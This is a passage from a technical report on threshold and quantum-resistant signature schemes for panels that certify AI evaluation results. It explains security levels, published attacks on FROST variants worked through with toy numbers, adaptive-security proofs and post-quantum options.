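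None of this helps if the device generated a bad key. In a message quoted by O'Connor (2020), Ruffing points out that a manufacturer could rig the random number generator to let the manufacturer predict every key the device creates. Distributed key generation offers some protection. In the earlier example, the developer's signing share of 10 was the sum of 5 from its own line plus 2 and 3 from the other parties. A manufacturer that could predict the developer's line would know only the 5, unless it could also read the private messages that delivered the 2 and the 3.

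### When the signers never see the weights or questions

A signature can't reveal what the signer doesn't know. In the double-blind pilot, AVERI never had the model's weights and Google DeepMind never had the questions. If each had signed the result on its own computer, neither could have leaked the other's secrets through its signature. Each could have leaked its own secrets that way, but it could also have done so without a signature, for example by email.

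The channel is also far too narrow to leak a model. At 252 bits per signature, eight gigabytes of weights would take about 254 million signatures, and 500 questions of 100 characters each would take about 1,600. But a 256-bit encryption key takes only two. If the developer runs the machine and has kept a copy of the evaluator's encrypted questions, it needs only that key to read them.

The danger is greatest when the signing program runs inside the evaluation's enclave, where it might be able to read the key. The panel should run the signing program outside that enclave. If it can't, it should use BLS and make sure the program can't choose the value of any field.

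A signing program always has access to its own signing share. Suppose the developer and the institute bought FROST devices from the same dishonest supplier, which could predict both sets of nonces. In the earlier example, the supplier would know that the group nonce was 6. From the published z = 7 and the challenge 8, it could compute (7 − 6)/8, which is 7 modulo 11, the group's whole secret key. A single honest device in the quorum would prevent this, so the parties should buy their devices from different suppliers. With threshold BLS, even two rigged devices couldn't leak the key through a valid signature.

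## How hard is it to forge an approval, now and with quantum computers?

A forger who can't steal enough signing shares and finds no bug in the software has to attack the mathematics. The security proofs for BLS and FROST show that anyone who could forge a signature this way could also solve a problem that mathematicians believe is infeasible, but nobody has proved that such an attack is impossible.

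### What a security proof says

Cryptographers describe the attacker's powers as a game. In the usual game for threshold signatures, the attacker controls the coordinator and up to t − 1 parties, and can ask the honest parties to approve any statements. It wins if it produces a valid signature on a statement that too few honest parties approved. The security proof describes a program that would use any winning attacker to solve a hard problem.

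For ordinary BLS signatures, the problem is to compute g^(xy) from g^x and g^y without knowing x or y. Bacho and Wagner outline how the proof works. The program tells the attacker that the public key is X = g^x. It doesn't know x, so it can't sign in the normal way, but it controls the hash function and uses it in two ways:

- For most statements, it picks a number k and sets the hash to M = g^k. It can then sign, because M^x equals X^k.
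- For the others, it sets the hash to M = Y·g^k, where Y = g^y. It can't sign these, but a forged signature on one of them reveals g^(xy).

In the toy group, let X = 13, Y = 8 and k = 2. The hash is 8·2^2 = 32, or 9 modulo 23, and the only valid signature on it is 9^7 = 4. The program divides the forger's 4 by X^2 = 8 and gets 12, which equals 2^(7·3), the answer to the problem.

The proof assumes that the hash function is a random oracle, an idealised function that returns a fresh random value for each new input. In practice, the parties use a fixed public function, so the proof can't rule out an attack that exploits how that function works. Cryptographers have built artificial schemes that fail in this way, but no such attack on BLS or Schnorr signatures is known.

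A proof can also be loose, meaning it guarantees less security than the hard problem has. The program above fails if the attacker asks for a signature on a statement from the second group, which becomes more likely as the attacker sees more signatures. Bacho and Wagner calculate that if the problem takes 2^128 steps and the attacker has seen 2^30 signatures, the proof guarantees only 98 bits of security, or about 2^98 steps. A computer doing a billion billion steps per second would need about 10,000 years for that many. For a panel that has signed 1,000 results, the guarantee drops by about 10 bits instead of 30.

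The proof for the Boneh-Drijvers-Neven coefficients is much looser, because it runs the forger twice. Its loss grows with the square of the number of hashes the attacker computes, so 2^40 hashes would cut a 128-bit guarantee to at most 48 bits. Nobody has turned this gap in the guarantee into an attack, but it is another reason for a small panel to use proofs of possession.

FROST's security proofs assume that the one-more discrete logarithm problem is hard. In this problem, the solver receives some random group elements and may ask for the exponents of any elements it chooses, but it must find more exponents than it asked for. The proofs use these queries to answer the attacker's signing requests without the honest parties' signing shares. This assumption is stronger than the one behind an ordinary Schnorr signature, which is that the plain discrete logarithm problem is hard.

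### Which approvals count?

If a 3-of-5 panel has one dishonest member, a valid signature should require the approval of two honest members. Under the standard definition, however, a signature no longer counted as a forgery once one honest member had approved the statement. In *Better than Advertised Security for Non-Interactive Threshold Signatures*, Bellare, Crites and colleagues instead proposed five levels of security, TS-UF-0 to TS-UF-4. In the table, a request is the coordinator's message to the quorum, which contains the statement, the list of signers and, in FROST, their commitments.

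| Level | Nobody can make a signature unless | Highest level shown for |
|---|---|---|
| TS-UF-0 | One honest party approved the statement | |
| TS-UF-1 | Enough honest parties approved it to reach the threshold together with the dishonest ones | Threshold BLS |
| TS-UF-2 | That many honest parties answered the same request | FROST2 |
| TS-UF-3 | So did every honest party whose genuine commitments were in the request | FROST |
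| TS-UF-4 | So did every honest party listed in the request | FROST with signed commitments |

Threshold BLS stops at the second level because anyone can combine parts from different sessions. Combining them does no harm if all the parts approve the same statement. Any scheme that reaches TS-UF-0 also reaches TS-UF-1, but the proof loses a factor that depends on the group's size. The factor is 3 for a 2-of-3 rule and 252 (about 8 bits) for a 6-of-10 rule.

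The FROST schemes also meet a stronger version of their security levels, which ties each signature to one request. Cryptographers mark the stronger version with an extra S, as in TS-SUF-3.

The top two levels matter if a panel keeps the requests as a record of who approved. Bellare and colleagues found that FROST falls short of TS-UF-4. *From TS-SUF-2 to TS-SUF-4* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack of this kind on a 3-of-5 panel with members numbered 5, 10, 11, 15 and 20. Parties 5 and 10 are dishonest. They send party 11 a request that lists parties 11, 15 and 20, with invented commitments for 15 and 20. Party 11's Lagrange coefficient is 25/3 both in that quorum and in the quorum of 5, 10 and 11, so the dishonest pair can complete the signature with their own shares. The signature then matches a request that lists parties 15 and 20, who never saw the request.

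Bellare and colleagues prevent this by having each party sign its commitments with a separate key. Every party checks these signatures before it answers. If a panel's members already sign their session messages to record who took part, the panel only needs to add this check.

Cremers, Peltonen and Zhao (2024), in *An Extended Hierarchy of Security Notions for Threshold Signature Schemes*, found a mistake in the ordering of the five levels. They built a scheme that met TS-UF-4 but not TS-UF-3, because its signers didn't check whether the commitments listed under their names were genuine. They fixed the ordering by making the top level stricter, and showed that signed commitments meet the stricter version too. Using a program that searches for attacks, they also found that only the top level makes a request reliable evidence of who signed.

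### FROST2+ and the weakness it repairs

FROST, as RFC 9591 specifies it, gives each signer its own binding factor, so a signer's work grows with the size of the quorum. FROST2 is a faster variant that uses one binding factor for all signers. This lets a dishonest signer cancel an honest signer's commitments, much as a rogue key cancels an honest key.

Take the 3-of-4 panel from the resharing example. The developer, the evaluator and the two institutes hold the shares 6, 4, 1 and 8, and the secret key is 7. The two institutes want a signature that appears to include the evaluator's approval:

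1. A request lists the developer, the evaluator and the first institute. The developer sends the commitments 16 and 4, and the evaluator sends 9 and 6.
2. The developer's Lagrange coefficient is 3 in this quorum but 2 in a quorum with both institutes. The ratio 2/3 is 8 modulo 11.
3. The first institute commits to 16^7/9 = 2 and 4^7/6 = 9, modulo 23. These values cancel the evaluator's nonces and multiply the developer's by 8.
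4. Suppose the shared binding factor is 3 and the challenge is 5. The developer's nonces are 4 and 2, so it answers 4 + 3·2 + 5·3·6 = 100, or 1.
5. The institutes multiply this answer by 8 and add their own terms, 5·9·1 = 45, or 1, and 5·1·8 = 40, or 7. The total is 16, or 5.

The group's commitment is R = 8, and the signature (8, 5) is valid because 2^5 and 8·13^5 both equal 9 modulo 23. The developer and the two institutes framed the evaluator as a signer, although it never answered. The threshold still held because those three parties were enough to meet it. The attack fails against FROST because the evaluator's separate binding factor stops its nonces from cancelling.

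Wang and colleagues repair FROST2 by making each party prove that it knows the exponents behind its commitments. A party with signing share x and nonces r and s picks another random number v and publishes V = g^v. It hashes V with its two commitments, its public share and the group public key to get a number e, then publishes

u = v + e·x + e²·r + e³·s.

The others check u against the public values before they answer. In the attack, the institute builds its commitments from other parties' commitments without knowing the exponents, so it can't compute a valid u. The repaired scheme, FROST2+, reaches TS-SUF-4 without giving anyone an extra signing key. The proof also covers keys that the parties create with PedPoP.

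The five authors work for Solv Protocol, a cryptocurrency company, and ran the speed tests themselves. They used a laptop and a modified copy of the Zcash Foundation's FROST library, with a threshold of 70 per cent. With 50 parties, FROST2+ made 3,333 signatures per second and FROST made 2,024. With 150 parties, the figures were 1,267 and 708. These tests left out checking commitments, which the parties can do in advance. When the tests included this step, FROST2+ made 2,160 signatures per second with 50 parties, compared with 3,012 for FROST2, but was still faster than FROST at every group size tested.

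A panel that signs a few results a month gains nothing from this speed. It can stay with the published FROST specification and add signed commitments if it needs the top level.

### Parties corrupted during use

All the placements in the table assume static corruption, where the attacker chooses which parties to control before the game starts. An adaptive attacker can watch signing sessions first, then break into whichever party looks most useful and learn its signing share and stored secrets. Real intruders behave more like adaptive attackers. Security against adaptive attackers is harder to prove because the program in the proof must be able to produce any party's share on demand.

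*On the Adaptive Security of FROST* (Crites, Katz and colleagues, 2025) proves two results. The first uses the same kind of assumptions as the static proof, but covers only half as many dishonest parties as the threshold is meant to tolerate, rounded down. A 6-of-10 panel should tolerate five dishonest parties, but the proof covers only two. A 2-of-3 panel should tolerate one, and the proof covers none.

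Their second result covers the full number but needs more assumptions. One is the algebraic group model, which considers only attackers that can show how they built each group element from the elements they were given. Another is that a new search problem, low-dimensional vector representation (LDVR), is hard. Crites and colleagues proved that LDVR is hard for some group sizes and numbers of dishonest parties.

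Crites and Stewart (2025), in *A Plausible Attack on the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures*, show why some assumption of this sort is necessary. Their attack uses only the public shares and needs no signing session. In the toy group with a 2-of-3 rule, the public shares of the developer, evaluator and institute are 12, 4 and 9, and the attack could go as follows:

1. The attacker multiplies two public shares to get its commitment, R = 12·4 = 48, or 2.
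2. It hashes R with a false statement. Suppose the challenge is 5.
3. It now needs the exponent behind 12·4·13^5. If the parties' shares lie on the line a + bx, this exponent is (a + b) + (a + 2b) + 5a = 7a + 3b.
4. The evaluator's share is a + 2b, and seven times that is 7a + 14b, which is the same as 7a + 3b modulo 11.
5. The attacker breaks into the evaluator, takes its share, 2, and computes z = 7·2 = 14, or 3.

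The signature (2, 3) is valid, since 2^3 and 2·13^5 are both 8 modulo 23. The attacker succeeded because the challenge happened to be 5. It would also have succeeded if the challenge had been 1, by robbing the developer, or 10, by robbing the institute. Any other challenge would have forced it to start again. A static attacker, which must choose its victim in advance, could succeed with only one challenge instead of three.

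In a group of the size used in practice, there are about 2^252 possible challenges. Against a 2-of-3 panel, the attack works on only three of them. Against a 6-of-10 panel it works on 252, one for each set of five parties whose key shares the attacker could steal, so the attack is hopeless against small panels. With 256 parties and a threshold of 129, there are about 2^252 such sets, so a suitable one probably exists. Nobody knows whether an attacker could find it efficiently, which is why Crites and Stewart call the attack only plausible. They have linked the search to a well-studied problem about error-correcting codes.

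*On the Adaptive Security of Key-Unique Threshold Signatures* (Ciampi, Crites and colleagues, 2025) studies schemes in which each public share determines one signing share, as in FROST and threshold BLS. It shows that a broad class of proof techniques cannot be used to prove adaptive security beyond the halfway point from simple assumptions, meaning those where the solver receives a problem and gets no further help.

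Newer schemes avoid this difficulty by changing the protocol. *Adaptively Secure Partially Non-Interactive Threshold Schnorr Signatures in the AGM* (Bacho, Chen and colleagues, 2025) masks the signature shares and does not need LDVR. *Fully Adaptive FROST with Identifiable Aborts from AOMDL* (Baecker, Gerhart and colleagues, 2025) also does not need LDVR. It keeps FROST's two rounds and can still identify a party that sends a bad share. *Adaptively-Secure Three Round Threshold Schnorr from DL* (2026) uses a third round so that it can rely on the plain discrete logarithm problem.

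Cremers and colleagues list a security proof for threshold BLS that holds even if the attacker can corrupt parties at any time, including during key generation. The Crites-Stewart attack produces a signature that passes Schnorr's check, so it doesn't apply to BLS.

### What the proofs mean for three to ten institutions

A small panel can also get adaptive security from a static proof in a cruder way, by having the program in the proof guess at the start which parties the attacker will corrupt. The program fails if it guesses wrong. Bellare and colleagues say this weakens the guarantee by a factor of 2^n for n parties, which they consider acceptable for small groups. The factor is 8 for three parties (3 bits of security) and 1,024 for ten (10 bits). With 100 parties, the loss of 100 bits would make the guarantee almost worthless.

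For three to ten institutions, the open questions about adaptive security are therefore a weak reason to choose one scheme over another. An attacker with an ordinary computer is far more likely to steal two shares, or to change what the signers see on their screens as the Bybit thieves did, than to solve any of the mathematical problems these proofs rely on.

### What a quantum computer could do

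A large enough quantum computer would break both BLS and Schnorr signatures. It could run Shor's algorithm, which solves the discrete logarithm problem efficiently (Sedghighadikolaei and Yavuz, 2023, *A Comprehensive Survey of Threshold Digital Signatures*).

In the toy group with the public key 13, the algorithm looks for a repeating pattern in the values 2^a·13^b across all pairs of exponents a and b. Since 13 is 2^7 in that group, raising a by 7 and lowering b by 1 leaves the value unchanged. An ordinary computer has to search for two pairs that match. A quantum computer can process all the pairs together and make them interfere, so that its measurements reveal the 7.

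A threshold gives no protection against this, because the attacker can compute the whole secret key from the group public key without stealing any shares. Refreshing the shares doesn't help either, because it leaves the public key unchanged. With a list of separate signatures, the attacker would have to break t keys instead of one, which only multiplies the work by t.

In March 2026, researchers at Google estimated that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, its basic units, could break a 256-bit elliptic-curve key within minutes. Such a machine would be far larger than any that existed then. BLS uses a curve with larger coordinates, so breaking it should take somewhat more qubits.

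Governments have set dates for replacing these signatures. In a November 2024 draft, the US standards institute, NIST, proposed disallowing elliptic-curve signatures after 2035. In March 2025, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to complete their most important migrations by 2031 and the rest by 2035.

### Old signatures and new forgeries

If a quantum computer breaks the panel's key in 2038, whoever controls the computer could sign a false release statement and backdate it to 2026, and readers could not tell it from a genuine one. A thief with enough key shares could do the same.

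The panel can prevent this by proving that its signatures existed before anyone could forge them. It can hash each release statement together with its signature and public key, and publish the hash in several places that keep dated records. Shor's algorithm doesn't break hash functions, so the forger couldn't make a false statement that matched an old hash. A reader in 2038 would accept only signatures whose hashes were published before an agreed cut-off date.

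If the dated record depends only on elliptic-curve signatures, the forger could backdate the record too. Keeping copies with independent organisations helps prevent this, as does adding a new timestamp with a quantum-resistant signature while the old timestamp is still trustworthy.

Quantum computers threaten secrecy differently, because an attacker can save encrypted data now and decrypt it later. A FROST signature will never reveal its quorum, since any quorum could have produced it. TAPS, the scheme with a tracing key, hides its signers with ElGamal encryption, which Shor's algorithm also breaks. A quantum computer could therefore reveal who signed a TAPS approval years earlier, even if the panel had promised its members lasting anonymity.

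### Separate quantum-resistant signatures

NIST published standards for quantum-resistant signatures in August 2024. The main one, ML-DSA, uses lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Its security depends on how hard it is to find short vectors that satisfy certain equations.

Each party can create an ML-DSA key and sign the release statement with it, and readers can count the signatures as before. This requires no new protocol. The table gives the sizes in bytes for the three standard strengths.

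| Method | 3 signers, signatures only | 3 signers, with public keys | 10 signers, signatures only | 10 signers, with public keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519, for comparison | 192 | 288 | 640 | 960 |
| ML-DSA-44 | 7,260 | 11,196 | 24,200 | 37,320 |
| ML-DSA-65 | 9,927 | 15,783 | 33,090 | 52,610 |
| ML-DSA-87 | 13,881 | 21,657 | 46,270 | 72,190 |

Even the largest entry is smaller than most photographs on a web page, so an evaluation panel can handle data of that size. Size is a much harder problem for a blockchain with thousands of signers.

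Lattice problems have had less scrutiny than elliptic curves, and someone may still find a faster way to solve them. A cautious panel could have each party sign twice, once with Ed25519 and once with ML-DSA, and tell readers to require both signatures. A forger would then have to break both systems. The parties should introduce the ML-DSA keys before quantum computers can forge elliptic-curve signatures, because after that the old keys can't be used to authenticate new ones.

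### Why threshold versions are harder

As in a Schnorr signature, an ML-DSA signer multiplies a secret by a challenge and adds a random nonce to get the answer. But in ML-DSA, the nonce, the secret and the answer must all consist of small numbers. An answer that is too large might reveal something about the secret, so the signer discards it and tries again. A signature takes about four or five attempts on average.

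Shamir's method doesn't keep small numbers small. In ML-DSA-65, each number in the secret is between −4 and 4, but the arithmetic is modulo 8,380,417. A party's share of such a number can be anything from 0 to 8,380,416, and so can the product of that share and its Lagrange coefficient. These products add up to the original small number, but each one is usually large.

Discarding answers is also harder in a group. If every party had to pass its own test and each passed one time in four, three parties would all pass once in 64 attempts, and ten parties about once in a million. The parties also have to keep failed attempts secret, because these could reveal the key.

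Designers have taken two routes, the first of which is to accept a new signature format. A recent two-round lattice scheme makes signatures of about 11 kilobytes even when 1,024 parties must sign, and the parties can complete the first round before they know the statement they will sign. The scheme relies on a new assumption, a lattice counterpart of the one-more problem behind FROST. Its signatures are shorter than four separate ML-DSA-65 signatures, so they save little space for a panel of ten and none for a panel of three.

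The other route is to produce standard ML-DSA signatures, which existing software can check. Sofía Celi and colleagues have designed a threshold version for up to six parties, with three rounds of messages in each signing attempt. This would suit a 2-of-3 panel that wanted a single key.

*Information-Theoretic Threshold Designated-Verifier Digital Signatures for Resource-Constrained Devices* (Wright, Abadi and Puthoor, 2026) describes a scheme that doesn't rely on computationally hard problems. The signers hold shares of secret functions of the form a·m + b modulo a prime, where m is the message, and each reader receives some of these functions in advance. The signers' results add up to the functions' outputs, and each reader checks the outputs it can compute. No amount of computing power helps a forger who doesn't know the functions.

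In the slowest configuration, each signer took about 25 milliseconds on a MacBook Pro and each reader took about 216 milliseconds. Wright and colleagues report that their scheme is about as fast as Threshold ML-DSA-87, a recent lattice scheme, and about twice as fast when there are many signers. But only readers who enrolled beforehand can check a signature, and the parties generally have to replace the secret functions after one use. A journalist could not verify a published score this way, though a treaty body with a fixed list of member states might be able to use the scheme.

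NIST has not chosen a threshold scheme. Sedghighadikolaei and Yavuz describe its call for submissions, which has one category for threshold versions of NIST's own standards and another for other schemes. NIST plans to study the submissions to shape its recommendations. Crites (2026) noted in *On the Adaptive Security of Threshold Schnorr Signatures*, a talk at NIST's January 2026 workshop on the subject, that NIST strongly preferred schemes with proofs of adaptive security in its draft call. A panel that wants quantum-resistant approvals before NIST finishes this work can use separate ML-DSA signatures.
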